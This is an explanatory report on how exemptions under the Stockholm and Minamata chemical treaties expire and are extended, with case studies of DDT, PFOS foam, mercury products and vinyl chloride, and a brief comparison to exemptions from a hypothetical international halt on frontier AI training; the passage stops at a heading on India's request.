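# Expiry and extension of exemptions under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions, and what they offer as a model for AI training exemptions

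## The two treaties and the uses they exempt

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants and the Minamata Convention on Mercury are international treaties that ban or restrict hazardous substances. Both let governments continue certain uses, often for a limited time, while they look for substitutes. A government usually has to register for such an exemption, which ends on a fixed date unless the treaty's members agree to extend it. The best-known permission is for DDT, an insecticide that some countries still use against malarial mosquitoes. The Stockholm Convention allows that use as an "acceptable purpose", a category with no general expiry date, so DDT's history is poor evidence of how the time-limited exemptions work in practice.

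### What the treaties control

Persistent organic pollutants, or POPs, are toxic, carbon-based chemicals that break down very slowly and build up in living tissue. According to the preamble to the Stockholm Convention on InforMEA, an online collection of environmental agreements, air, water and migratory species carry them across borders, and they accumulate far from where they were released. Their concentrations rise at each step up the food chain, which puts Arctic indigenous communities who eat traditional foods at particular risk. Arctic Portal's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* lists health effects including certain cancers, birth defects and damage to the immune, reproductive and nervous systems. Because the chemicals travel so far, no government can protect its population by acting alone.

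Mercury is an element, so it cannot be destroyed. It reaches air and water through the weathering of rock, mining, waste incineration and the burning of fossil fuels, and manufacturers put it into thermometers, batteries, fluorescent lamps, dental fillings and skin-lightening creams. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties to the Minamata Convention* (2025), mercury can impair the neurological development of a fetus, and researchers have linked high levels in adults to brain and nerve damage, heart disease and lowered fertility. The convention is named after Minamata Bay in Japan, where two sisters, aged two and five, were diagnosed with mercury poisoning in 1956. Their story came to stand for tens of thousands of other victims, as António Guterres recalls in his foreword to the convention's official booklet (2017).

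Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on 22 May 2001. It entered into force on 17 May 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and had 186 parties in May 2025. A party is a state, or a regional organisation such as the European Union, that has accepted the treaty's obligations. The United States signed the convention but has not ratified it, so it is not a party. Governments adopted the Minamata Convention on 10 October 2013. It entered into force on 16 August 2017 and had 153 parties in November 2025.

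### Listing

Both treaties work through annexes rather than banning hazardous substances in general. An obligation begins when the parties add an entry to an annex, a step called listing.

The Stockholm Convention lists chemicals in three annexes. Parties must eliminate the production and use of those in Annex A and restrict those in Annex B, while Annex C covers pollutants that form as unintended by-products. The treaty began with twelve substances, known as the "dirty dozen", and the parties have been adding more since 2009. Almost all intentionally produced chemicals on the list are in Annex A. Annex B has only two entries, DDT and the industrial chemical PFOS with its related compounds (Ohno Woodall, 2026, *Ongoing GMP efforts of the Stockholm Convention Secretariat*).

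Any party may propose a chemical for listing. The treaty's secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information and passes it to the POPs Review Committee (POPRC), a body of government-designated experts in chemical assessment or management. The committee first screens the chemical for the defining traits of a POP. If it passes, the committee writes a risk profile to assess whether long-range transport of the chemical is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action. It then examines possible control measures in a risk management evaluation and makes a recommendation to the parties, who decide. A proposal can proceed without full scientific certainty. The process can be slow. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a widely used industrial chemical, were under review for ten years before the committee recommended listing them. The parties listed them in 2017 with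 several exemptions.

The Minamata Convention covers only mercury and its compounds, so its annexes list uses of mercury. Annex A covers products with deliberately added mercury, and Annex B covers manufacturing processes that use it. Each product in the first part of Annex A has a phase-out date, after which parties may not allow its manufacture, import or export. Parties keep adding dates. In 2023 they set dates for certain batteries, switches and relays, fluorescent lamps and cosmetics, and required that polyurethane production stop using mercury catalysts by 2025. In 2025 they agreed to phase out dental amalgam by 2034.

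### Three kinds of permission

The simplest permission applies to every party because the negotiators wrote it into an annex. Annex A of the Stockholm Convention lists polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which electrical equipment such as transformers and capacitors may contain, but a note to the annex lets all parties keep using equipment already in service without registering. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), an unofficial copy of the treaty, sets out the conditions: the equipment must be intact and must not leak, it must not be in areas where people produce or process food, and parties are to take it out of use by 2025, subject to review. When the parties met in spring 2025, many reported progress, while others expressed serious concern about the deadlines. Article 4 of the Minamata Convention, in the edition republished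 by Certifico, similarly recognises "exclusions" written into Annex A, which are separate from the exemptions that individual parties register.

The body of the Stockholm Convention contains a wider carve-out. The convention's controls on production, use and trade generally do not apply to quantities of a chemical to be used for laboratory-scale research. This carve-out, too, is open to everyone and has no end date.

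A specific exemption is narrower. It covers a named production or use of a named chemical, and only parties that have registered for it may rely on it. For example, registered parties may currently still use UV-328, an ultraviolet filter for plastics that was listed in 2023, in the mechanical separators inside blood collection tubes. Registration is easy. Under Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention, a state notifies the secretariat in writing, and the article does not require other parties to approve the entry. The secretariat keeps a public register of which parties hold which exemptions and when each one ends, normally after five years. Keeping an exemption past that date is harder than registering for it.

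Minamata exemptions follow the same broad pattern, in that a party registers to continue past a phase-out date. For products, a party that had already cut the large majority of its listed mercury products to a minimal level could choose its own measures instead of following the phase-out dates, but it then gave up the right to claim exemptions for the product categories concerned.

Acceptable purposes exist only in Annex B of the Stockholm Convention. Parties register for both acceptable purposes and specific exemptions, but only specific exemptions have an end date by default. The main example of an acceptable purpose is DDT for disease vector control, meaning the control of insects that carry disease. The treaty restricts this use to places where no equally effective and efficient alternative is available, and the parties periodically re-examine whether it is still needed.

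DDT's original entry included both an acceptable purpose and a specific exemption, which allowed its use as an intermediate in making another pesticide, dicofol. According to the Stockholm Convention secretariat's *Specific Exemptions* page, specific exemptions for DDT are no longer available, but the acceptable purpose still is. Each permission applies to a particular use, so one chemical can have both kinds. PFOS, the other Annex B entry, still has specific exemptions for some metal plating and certain fire-fighting foams.

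### Why negotiators allowed exemptions

The secretariat explains that exemptions exist for uses where alternatives "do not exist yet or are not readily available", and that the fixed period gives a party time to find or adopt one. In some cases, though, the obstacle is the long life of equipment already in service, which would need repair even if a substitute were found. The parties let makers of spare parts for certain aircraft keep using the flame retardant decabromodiphenyl ether until those aircraft leave service. For parts of some older vehicles, the exemption runs until the end of the vehicle's life or 2036, whichever comes first.

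A second reason for the exemptions is probably to make it easier for states to join. The secretariat does not give this reason, but the structure of the Stockholm Convention suggests it. The treaty forbids reservations, which let a state join an agreement while declining part of it. Without exemptions, a government that could not yet give up one pesticide would have had to stay out altogether. Article 4 instead lets a state register for exemptions "on becoming a Party". Exemptions may also help when chemicals are listed later, because a party that can exempt one difficult use has less reason to refuse the whole listing, as the treaty allows.

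According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), delegates negotiating the listing of chlorpyrifos, an agricultural insecticide, first ruled out a general exemption for farming and began narrowing the requests to particular combinations of crop and pest. Many parties then requested more exemptions, and the final listing also allows use against locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks and termites. Critics objected that POPRC had already reviewed the exemptions, and that requests made directly to the parties bypassed its scientific scrutiny. Supporters cited food security and the lack of alternatives proven in their own conditions. Both sides may be right, since a government can have a real need and still benefit from raising it where experts will not test it. The parties can also list a chemical without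 any exemptions, as they did in 2022 with PFHxS, an industrial chemical.

### How the parties decide

All parties to each treaty meet as a Conference of the Parties (COP), which makes the treaty's decisions. Recent meetings have been two years apart. Stockholm's COP-12 took place in April and May 2025, and Minamata's COP-6 in November 2025. The secretariats prepare these meetings, circulate documents and assist parties, but they do not vote. POPRC's advice does not bind the COP. POPRC seeks consensus on its recommendations but can adopt them by a two-thirds vote if that fails.

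The COPs have no such fallback for most of their decisions. Rule 45 of their rules of procedure is supposed to settle how parties vote on matters of substance, but under both treaties part of that rule is still in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. Stockholm parties put the issue off to COP-13 when they met in 2025, and Minamata parties put it off to COP-7. In the meantime they decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision by formally objecting, even if every other party supports it. Stockholm parties first considered a mechanism for dealing with non-compliance at COP-1 and did not agree on one until 2023.

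Amendments to the annexes follow a separate rule, set out in the treaty text. According to the secretariat's *Amendments* page for the Stockholm Convention, only a party may propose an amendment, and the secretariat must circulate it six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they may adopt the amendment by a three-fourths majority of the parties present and voting, not counting abstentions. A change to Annex A, B or C takes effect one year after formal notice to the parties, except for those that declare within that year that they cannot accept it. Some parties have stronger protection because a state may declare, when it joins, that no such amendment binds it until it ratifies that amendment separately.

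A vote is rare but possible. In 2023, parties to the Rotterdam Convention, a sister treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, voted on a proposed new annex, which narrowly missed the three-fourths majority it needed.

Adding an exemption to Annex A or B of the Stockholm Convention amends the annex, so a large majority could in principle adopt it despite objections. Article 4 lets the COP extend the end date of an exemption that a party already holds, but it specifies no majority, so the decision falls under the unfinished rule 45 and, in practice, requires consensus.

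Parties to the Minamata Convention take decisions by consensus unless the treaty specifies a majority. SPREP's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*, a factsheet from the Pacific region's environment programme, attributes this to the parties' failure to agree on voting provisions, but slightly overstates the rule by applying it to all decisions. At least one of the exceptions concerns an expiry date. Article 3 offered parties a simplified procedure for mercury imports that would close to newcomers after COP-2 unless a simple majority voted to keep it open. Negotiators were able to attach a voting rule to an end date when they wanted one.

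The members of an international halt on training frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, would face a similar choice if they allowed exceptions. A training exemption would permit a defined training run that the halt otherwise forbids, perhaps for a medical or safety purpose. If the members decided by consensus and could not agree, an exemption with an end date would stop on that date, while one without an end date would continue until every member, including its holder, agreed to end it.

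## Expiry as the default

Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention and Article 6 of the Minamata Convention set the end dates. Article 6 is stricter because it allows each exemption only one extension and ends all exemptions ten years after the phase-out date, while Article 4 has no such limit.

### Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention

Under the consolidated text of the Stockholm Convention (2020), a state that registers for an exemption when it joins does not have to give reasons. Existing parties may also register when the COP lists a new chemical. A registration expires five years after the treaty takes effect for the chemical, unless the party chooses an earlier date or the COP grants an extension.

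The five years run from the chemical's listing, not from the party's registration. A state that joined three years after a listing took effect would have two years left. On a literal reading, a state that joined after the five years would be registering for an exemption that had already expired, and Article 4 sets no separate expiry date for states that join late.

A party that wants to extend its exemption must submit a report justifying its continuing need. The secretariat circulates the report to all parties, and the COP may then extend the expiry date by up to five years. In deciding, the COP must take account of the special circumstances of developing countries and economies in transition. Article 4 sets no limit on the number of extensions, so a party could keep renewing its exemption for as long as the COP agreed. A party may also withdraw its exemption at any time by writing to the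 secretariat.

Once the last party has left the register for a type of exemption, no party can register for that type again. This rule, in Article 4(9) of the Stockholm Convention, takes effect without a vote. In 2015 the COP simply noted that the rule now applied to six groups of PFOS uses, among them carpets, leather and paper packaging. The 2019 decision *Exemptions* recorded the same outcome for lindane, an insecticide used to treat head lice and scabies, and for further PFOS uses, including hard-metal plating.

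Under this rule, a type of exemption stays open as long as one party is registered for it. When the last party withdraws or its registration expires, the exemption closes to every country, including those that have not yet joined the treaty. The COP can still write a new exemption into the annex. The 2019 decision closed the PFOS exemption for hard-metal plating in general, but Annex B, as amended at the same meeting, still offered a narrower one for hard-metal plating in closed-loop systems.

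### Article 6 of the Minamata Convention

The Minamata negotiators kept most of this structure and tightened it. Under the treaty text, a state registers when it becomes a party or, for a product or process added later, by the date the amendment takes effect for that state. It must explain in an attached statement why it needs the exemption. It can register for a whole category in the annexes or for a narrower one that it defines itself. The exemption expires five years after the phase-out date unless the state chooses a shorter period.

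The COP may extend an exemption at a party's request, for five years or for a shorter period if the party asks for one. Paragraph 6 allows only one extension per product for each phase-out date. Under paragraph 9, no party may have an exemption in effect more than ten years after the phase-out date. The ten-year limit expressly covers manufacturing processes as well as products, whereas the one-extension rule mentions only products.

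Paragraph 8 is Minamata's counterpart to Stockholm's closing rule. Registration closes five years after the phase-out date, unless at least one party still holds an exemption that the COP has extended. If one does, a state joining the convention may still register, but its exemption ends ten years after the phase-out date, however recently it registered. India and Thailand, for example, hold extended exemptions for switches and relays, so a state that joined in 2028 could register for those products until the end of 2030. A long-standing party that had let its own exemption lapse could not register again, because it is no longer "becoming a Party".

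The treaty is even stricter about new factories. Under Article 5, a party may not allow mercury to be used in a process listed in Annex B at a factory that did not exist when the treaty took effect for that party. The rule allows no exemptions, though it does not cover polyurethane production.

Even a unanimous COP could not grant the same party a second extension for the same product and phase-out date. The parties would have to amend the treaty itself, and the amendment would take effect only after three-quarters of them had ratified it, and only for those that had. The phase-out date is easier to change because it is in an annex. The parties can amend an annex by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, and most of them need not ratify the change. Nothing in Article 6 prevents them from replacing a date with a later one, which would restart both the five-year and the ten-year count. A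 large majority could therefore extend an exemption beyond the original ten-year limit, which a single holder cannot do alone.

Parties may withdraw their Minamata exemptions early, but none of the fourteen holders had done so by July 2025, according to the Minamata Convention's *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (2025). They had little reason to, since Article 6 places no burden on parties that keep a registration. Some registrations were very broad, such as those of Botswana and Madagascar to import every product in the first part of Annex A. The register shows what governments were permitted to do, which may be much more than they did.

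### The dates in practice

Mirex, an insecticide used against termites, was one of the Stockholm Convention's original chemicals. The treaty took effect for mirex on 17 May 2004, so a registered exemption would expire five years later, on 17 May 2009. One full extension could have moved the expiry to 2014 and a second to 2019, and the treaty set no final deadline.

The Minamata Convention, adopted in 2013, set a phase-out date of 2020 for mercury thermometers, giving manufacturers about seven years' notice. A party with an exemption could continue until 31 December 2025. With an extension, it could continue until the end of 2030, seventeen years after the treaty's adoption, and then it would have to stop.

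| | Stockholm: original chemicals | Minamata: products with a 2020 date | Minamata: chlor-alkali production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt the treaty | May 2001 | October 2013 | October 2013 |
| The ban begins | 17 May 2004 | End of 2020 | End of 2025 |
| The exemption expires without an extension | 17 May 2009 | End of 2025 | End of 2030 |
| Latest end after one extension | 17 May 2014 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
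| Latest end after further extensions | No limit | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Chlor-alkali plants make chlorine and caustic soda by passing an electric current through brine, and some older ones use liquid mercury as an electrode. The Minamata Convention register lists five parties with exemptions for the mercury process until 2030: Argentina, Ghana, Iran, Peru and the United States. The United States is a party to the Minamata Convention but not to the Stockholm Convention.

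Mexico has no such exemption, and as an existing party it can no longer register for one. In 2025 it presented the treaty's compliance committee with a strategy for ending mercury use in its chlor-alkali production. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the committee welcomed the strategy and recommended that Mexico carry it out by 2028. A phase-out date makes a use of mercury unlawful, but the use may continue for some time afterwards.

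### Who has to act

A default is what happens when nobody acts, so one can find a permission's default by asking who must act for the use to continue.

Under Articles 4 and 6, an exemption is extended only if the holder asks for an extension and the COP grants it. If the holder misses its chance to ask, or the parties cannot agree, the exemption lapses without anyone having to prove that the use has become unnecessary.

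The Stockholm Convention reverses part of this burden for a "closed-system site-limited intermediate". This is a listed chemical that a factory makes and then converts, in closed equipment on a single site, into a substance without the traits of a POP. Because little of the listed chemical should escape, notes to Annexes A and B let a party allow the process by notifying the secretariat. The notice must give the quantities involved, a description of the process, and the amount of the original chemical that remains in the final product, according to the Convention's *Articles in use / Closed-system site-limited intermediates* page. The permission lasts ten years. The party can renew it for another ten by sending a new notice, unless the COP reviews the use and decides otherwise, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. The permission is not a specific exemption under the treaty, so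 the five-year limit does not apply. The drafters excluded many Annex A chemicals from the rule, including aldrin and lindane.

The Stockholm Convention's *Notifications of production and use of chemicals as closed-system site-limited intermediates* lists only four entries, from three countries. Brazil notified the secretariat in September 2004 that it used DDT to make the pesticide dicofol, and its permission ended exactly ten years later. China notified two uses in 2005 and withdrew both in 2014. India's use of DDT to make dicofol ended in 2020.

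China's notices show how little scrutiny this procedure requires. One covered 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes of DDT, most of it for dicofol. China stated that only about 40 per cent of dicofol production moved DDT "from pipeline to pipeline", which suggests that much of the rest did not take place in a fully closed system. The notice still stayed in force for nine years, and the treaty did not require anyone to approve it first.

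India renewed its permission by notice rather than by asking for an extension. It sent a new notice in March 2014, and in 2015 the COP noted that, on the basis of this notice, the use "has been extended" until 15 May 2024. PAN International's *Decisions taken at the 2015 Conference of the Parties* (2015), a summary by a network that campaigns against hazardous pesticides, describes this as an extension that India "was granted". That wording is misleading because the notice itself had produced the extension, and the COP only had to refrain from stopping it.

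Four years later, in 2019, the COP listed dicofol itself in Annex A, so dicofol no longer met the condition that the final product must not be a POP. The COP then decided that no notice for making dicofol in this way would be available after 15 December 2020. India lost more than three years of the period it had expected. Even so, its production had lawfully continued for more than eleven years after May 2009, when a specific exemption for the same use would have expired unless extended.

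Some permissions continue without a new notice. DDT's acceptable purpose, for example, stays in place after each review unless the parties decide to remove it. A review can end with the parties asking for more research or urging countries to switch to alternatives. A permission can also have both periodic reviews and an end date. The Stockholm Convention lets parties recycle articles containing certain flame retardants until 2030 at the latest, and the COP reviews the need for this at every second meeting.

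Because decisions under these rules are made by consensus, one party can end an exemption that is due to lapse by refusing to extend it. But when a use continues by notice or under periodic review, one party can keep it going by blocking a decision to stop it, and that party may be the country whose use is in question. India could probably have tried to block the 2019 decision on dicofol notices, although its legal case would have been weak once dicofol was listed.

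Governments may not use their power to refuse an extension. In 2025 several delegates doubted that three requests for Minamata extensions met the treaty's requirements, but no party blocked them. A government that objects openly may damage its relations with the requesting country, and it may later need an extension itself.

A lone objector has less power to block an amendment to an annex. In 2015 India strongly opposed the listing of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. PAN International reports that the parties took the first vote in the Stockholm Convention's history and listed the chemical, with exemptions for utility poles and their crossarms. The parties could try to end DDT's acceptable purpose in the same way, because it is part of an annex. But a party can opt out of an annex amendment, so a majority vote cannot bind a party that is determined to keep using a chemical.

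Consensus also affects the end date that the parties set. When they discussed dental amalgam in 2025, all but two wanted to phase it out by 2030. One wanted 2034 and another wanted no date. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the party that wanted no date gave way, but the party that wanted 2034 did not, and everyone accepted 2034, four years later than most had wanted. Without an agreement, amalgam would have had no phase-out date, so the parties that wanted 2030 had more to lose by holding out.

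### An end that depends on a finding

Negotiators sometimes tie the end of a use to an event because they do not know when a substitute will be ready. The Minamata Convention does this for vinyl chloride monomer, the raw material for PVC plastic. Most of the world makes it from ethylene, without mercury. Some factories, mainly in China, make it from acetylene with a mercury compound as the catalyst. The Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of environmental groups, says in its *ZMWG COP6 Statement on VCM* (2025) that this is the largest remaining intentional use of mercury in industry and that mercury mines supply a significant part of the mercury used.

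Annex B gives no phase-out date for this process. Parties must stop using mercury in it five years after the COP finds that mercury-free catalysts "based on existing processes" are technically and economically feasible. Until then, they must reduce their reliance on mined mercury, support research into substitutes and report on their progress. They also had to halve the mercury used per unit of production between 2010 and 2020. The ban on new mercury-using plants also applies, but none of these duties ends the use of mercury in existing plants.

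In 2023 the COP invited parties and organisations to submit evidence on the substitutes. The secretariat summarised the responses in the Minamata Convention's *Consideration of the feasibility of mercury-free alternatives for manufacturing vinyl chloride monomer* (2025). China had evaluated catalysts based on gold, copper and ruthenium, and three enterprises had demonstrated large-scale production. China concluded that mercury-free catalysts were not economically feasible, that their technical feasibility was still uncertain, and that their environmental risks were unclear. Switzerland cited full-scale plants running on gold and copper catalysts and judged them economically competitive. The United States pointed out that commercial plants were already using gold catalysts, including some in China.

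Both sides could draw on the same trials. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) had been running a project in China since 2018 to reduce mercury use in vinyl chloride production. UNIDO reported that test runs with gold and copper catalysts had met some technical and economic difficulties. The Zero Mercury Working Group and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, cited information from that project, scientific literature and news reports to argue that the catalysts had been shown to work. The secretariat reported the disagreement without ruling on it.

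Some of the evidence may also fall outside the annex's test. Brazil and Norway pointed to ethylene-based production, which is clearly feasible because most of the industry uses it. But the annex refers to mercury-free *catalysts* "based on existing processes". If this means catalysts that an acetylene plant could adopt, the success of ethylene plants does not show that the test is met. The strongest evidence for a finding is therefore the acetylene plants that already run without mercury, since they meet the test on either reading.

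At the COP in November 2025, the European Union, Norway and the United States proposed that the parties make the finding and start the five-year count. The African Group and seven individual countries, including Iran and Thailand, supported the proposal. China objected that the feasibility of the catalysts was still highly uncertain and called for further discussion in a smaller group, which India backed. That group worked all week without reaching consensus. One party refused to accept the evidence and asked instead for a report on the criteria and indicators for judging feasibility. The Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6* (2025) identifies that party as China and adds that no other party took this position.

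China's request has some merit, because the treaty does not define "technically and economically feasible". A catalyst that works in one plant may be too expensive in another, and the UNIDO trials had found difficulties. Agreed criteria would show what evidence was still missing, and China would find it harder to resist a finding of feasibility once its factories had met the criteria.

Other parties replied that the treaty does not call for such criteria and that adding them could set a dangerous precedent. Their concern is reasonable. The COP would presumably have to adopt the criteria by consensus too, so China could delay the finding twice, first by disputing the criteria and then by disputing whether the evidence met them. Parties could make the same demand whenever the COP had to judge whether a substitute was ready. A report with a firm deadline might have addressed both concerns, but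 the parties agreed only to reconsider the matter at COP-7, in June 2027.

A finding in November 2025 would have ended the use in November 2030. If the parties make the finding in June 2027 instead, the use can continue until June 2032, and each further postponement delays the end date. China gains this time without having to request an extension or justify a continuing need. Until the COP makes the finding, the clause in effect permits the use with no end date, although it looks like an expiry rule.

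A clause of this kind can work when no party is determined to resist it. Annex B contains a nearly identical one for sodium and potassium methylate and ethylate, a small group of industrial chemicals. In 2023 the parties agreed that producing these without mercury was feasible, so mercury use must end in 2028. At the same meeting they directly set an end date for mercury use in polyurethane production.

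The parties could in principle set a date for vinyl chloride by amending the annex, with a three-fourths vote if necessary, but China could decline to be bound. If the original treaty had given vinyl chloride the same 2025 phase-out date as chlor-alkali production, China could have registered for an exemption when it joined. It could then have continued past 2030 only if no other party objected, and its exemption would have ended by 2035. China might not have accepted such a date in 2013, when the substitutes were less developed, and the finding clause may have been the most the other negotiators could get.

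## How parties ask for more time and who decides

Under both treaties, only the Conference of the Parties (COP) can extend an exemption. The two COPs have decided requests from four countries so far, all in 2025, and granted every one. The Stockholm COP granted South Korea's request in May, after a year of circulation, comment and review. The Minamata COP granted requests from Thailand, Bangladesh and India in November, at the same meeting where it first adopted a procedure for such requests.

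### The Stockholm timetable

Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention requires a party to justify its continuing need for an exemption but sets no deadlines. The Conference of the Parties (COP) worked out the steps at its first, third, fourth and seventh meetings. The *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* sets deadlines that count back from the last COP meeting before the exemption expires.

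The party must submit its report, in any format it likes, at least twelve months before the meeting where the COP will decide. The secretariat circulates the report at least eleven months before the meeting and asks parties and observers, such as environmental groups, for any other relevant information. They have until six months before the meeting to reply. The secretariat translates the replies where necessary and sends the whole file to the parties at least five months before the meeting. It also does its own review of the evidence, including the technology, costs, alternatives and options for controlling emissions, and must get its report to parties and observers at least three months before the meeting. POPRC has no set role in this timetable, although it reviews some whole categories of use.

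How far ahead of expiry a party must report varies because the deadlines depend on when the COP meets, which is now about every two years. If a COP falls just before an exemption expires, the party's report is due about a year before expiry. If a COP falls just after expiry, the party has to use the previous one, and its report is due almost three years before expiry. The party would then have to justify its continuing need little more than two years into a five-year exemption, when it may not yet know how well the substitutes work.

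### South Korea's fire-fighting foam

South Korea wanted to keep using fire-fighting foams that contain PFOS or the related industrial chemical PFOA. Its exemptions covered foam in installed systems for liquid-fuel (class B) fires and were due to expire on 2 June 2026.

That date fits the five-year rule if the listing took effect for South Korea on 2 June 2021. The COP had listed PFOA and revised the PFOS entry in spring 2019. Such changes normally bind parties one year after formal notice, so June 2021 looks late. The most likely explanation is that South Korea is one of the parties that must ratify each amendment separately, so its five years began only when the amendments bound it. This would also explain why two chemicals in different annexes had the same expiry date.

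COP-12 opened on 28 April 2025 and was the last meeting before the exemptions expired. South Korea therefore had to file by 28 April 2024, just over 25 months before expiry. The Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register* lists the dates of the later steps.

| Step | Deadline for COP-12 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The party submits its report | 28 April 2024 | South Korea submitted its report before the secretariat circulated it on 8 May |
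| The secretariat circulates the report | 28 May 2024 | Circulated on 8 May 2024 |
| Parties and observers send information | 28 October 2024 | Five parties replied between 1 July and 30 October |
| The secretariat sends out the whole file | 28 November 2024 | A revised request followed on 10 December |
| The secretariat circulates its review | 28 January 2025 | Circulated on 24 January 2025 |
| The COP decides | At the meeting | Decided on 2 May 2025 |

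Only five of the treaty's 186 parties sent information in the written stage: Guatemala, Nigeria, Myanmar, the European Union and Peru. Peru's reply arrived two days after the deadline, but the COP took note of it along with the others.

A more serious weakness is that the timetable has no second round of comments when a party changes its request. The secretariat sent South Korea's revised request to parties and observers on 10 December 2024, six weeks after the deadline for comments, and sent additional information from South Korea on 27 December. The five parties that commented had therefore responded to an earlier version. The secretariat could take the new material into account, but it circulated its own review only four weeks after South Korea's last submission.

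South Korea's reasons appear in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), which set out how the EU would respond. South Korea had already banned the manufacture, import and sale of these foams, but it still had stockpiles and said it might need more time to manage them safely. In the meantime, petrochemical plants, airports and other sites might use the foam on a large fire if the alternatives were not effective enough.

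A country can need time to dispose of old firefighting foam without needing to spray it on fires. An exemption for use mainly addresses the need to spray it, so South Korea's case for an extension depended on how well fluorine-free or other substitute foams perform in very large fires. The EU supported the request to give South Korea more time to bring in alternatives, noting that the extension would apply only to South Korea and that the request complied with the review process.

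Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that when the secretariat introduced South Korea's request on 30 April, many parties expressed reservations about the continued use of PFOA. They also worried about the precedent of adding exceptions after a chemical had been listed. This second concern only partly fits the case, because South Korea was asking to extend an existing exemption for fire-fighting foam, one of eight exemptions that the parties had agreed when they listed PFOA in 2019.

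A contact group, a smaller negotiating session open to interested parties, discussed the request on 2 May. Delegates suggested limiting the scope or length of the extension and making sure it applied only to South Korea. The plenary adopted the decision later that day, and observers deplored the continued use of PFOA in foams.

In decision SC-12/1, the COP extended both exemptions by four years, to 2 June 2030. Article 4 would have allowed a fifth year, to June 2031. The shorter period may have come from the contact group, where delegates raised the length of the extension, or from South Korea's own revision in December. The COP agreed "to the requests" in its decision, which slightly favours the second explanation. It also took note of the secretariat's review and the information from the five parties. The Stockholm Convention secretariat records no other use of this procedure, so there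 is no refused request to compare with South Korea's.

### What Article 6 asks for

The Minamata Convention gives the COP more guidance on what to consider. Under Article 6(6), as the Minamata Convention secretariat summarised it for the parties, the COP must take "due account" of the following:

- **(a)** a report from the party that justifies the need for the extension and describes what it has done, and plans to do, to end that need as soon as feasible;
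- **(b)** available information, including on alternatives that contain no mercury or use less of it;
- **(c)** the party's current or planned activities for storing mercury and disposing of mercury waste in an environmentally sound way.

These three criteria, as delegates called them, are closer to a list of topics. Article 6 does not specify how strong the evidence must be or require a party to prove that no alternative exists. The COP "may" grant an extension after considering them, so it could refuse a well-documented request or grant a poor one.

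Before November 2025 the treaty also had no timetable for requests. The secretariat told parties to file by 8 September 2025, eight weeks before the meeting opened on 3 November. The COP's rules of procedure require supporting documents to be available six weeks before a meeting, and the secretariat added two weeks to process them. There was no organised round of comments, and the secretariat did not review the evidence.

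### Thailand's request

Thailand filed first. The secretariat received its letter on 25 July 2025 and published it as the Minamata Convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025). Thailand asked for five more years, to 2030, for six categories of product:

- switches and relays;
- compact fluorescent lamps;
- linear fluorescent lamps;
- cold cathode and external electrode fluorescent lamps, which light electronic displays;
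- high-pressure mercury vapour lamps;
- non-electronic measuring devices such as thermometers and blood pressure gauges.

For the first four, Thailand's main reason was that its regulations were unfinished. It still had to amend industrial standards, hold hearings, create customs codes for products containing mercury and issue a ministerial regulation. It added that testing the efficiency and accuracy of alternatives would take more time. For mercury vapour lamps and measuring devices, it said it needed to compile a national inventory and develop ways to phase the products out.

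Thailand had made some progress. It had notified the World Trade Organization of a draft regulation in February 2024 and announced an industrial standard restricting mercury in products that March. It also planned a two-year project, due to start in mid-2025, to train testing laboratories and study the effects of the proposed legislation. But the phase-out date for these products was 2020, so most of this work began more than three years late. Thailand's exemption had made the delay lawful, and Thailand gave little explanation in its request for why the regulations had not come sooner.

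Some of Thailand's evidence also weakened its case. Of the 45 factories in its database that made electrical switches or fluorescent lamps between 2017 and 2024, only one used mercury as a raw material, for fluorescent lamps. If that count is right, ending production would have affected very few factories. Imports may have been the larger problem. Thailand reported fourteen licensed importers of linear fluorescent lamps alone, but their licences covered a general safety standard and did not show how many of the lamps exceeded the treaty's mercury limits. The customs codes it listed covered broad classes of goods such as electrical switches, and it had planned but not yet introduced codes specific to mercury products.

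The attachment also gave the requested end date as 2023 in several places, evidently a mistake for 2030. The secretariat circulated the request without formal editing and in English only.

### Bangladesh's request

Bangladesh asked for more than Thailand and supplied much less information. The secretariat received Bangladesh's letter by the 8 September deadline, and Bangladesh resubmitted it with technical changes on 15 September. The updated version, published as the Minamata Convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025), listed nine rows of products, including all six of Thailand's categories as well as batteries, cosmetics, and a group of pesticides, biocides and topical antiseptics. Bangladesh wanted to import all of these until 2030, and to manufacture and export most of them.

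Bangladesh's answers to the three parts of Article 6(6) took up less than a page and covered all the products together. To explain why it needed an extension, Bangladesh said it had joined the treaty expecting technical and financial support. It had asked the Specific International Programme, the convention's capacity-building fund, to pay for a project to assess existing stocks and promote alternatives. The application failed because many countries were competing for limited money. With five more years, Bangladesh planned to find funding, survey the market, test and adopt alternatives, and raise public awareness.

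It said that it lacked market research and information on alternatives because of financial constraints. It also said that it had too little data on mercury stocks and discarded products, and that safe disposal remained a challenge.

A government with no money for a survey cannot easily document its needs, and refusing an extension for that reason would penalise countries for being poor. But Bangladesh could not say how much of each product it used or whether substitutes were already on sale, so nobody could tell from the request which of the nine rows it needed. A shorter extension for a few products, with funding for a survey, would have better matched the problem it described.

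The inclusion of cosmetics was particularly hard to defend. Bangladesh asked to be allowed to manufacture, import and export skin-lightening soaps and creams with more than one part per million of mercury. But at the same COP, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it supported an African Group proposal for stronger action against cosmetics containing mercury.

### India's request

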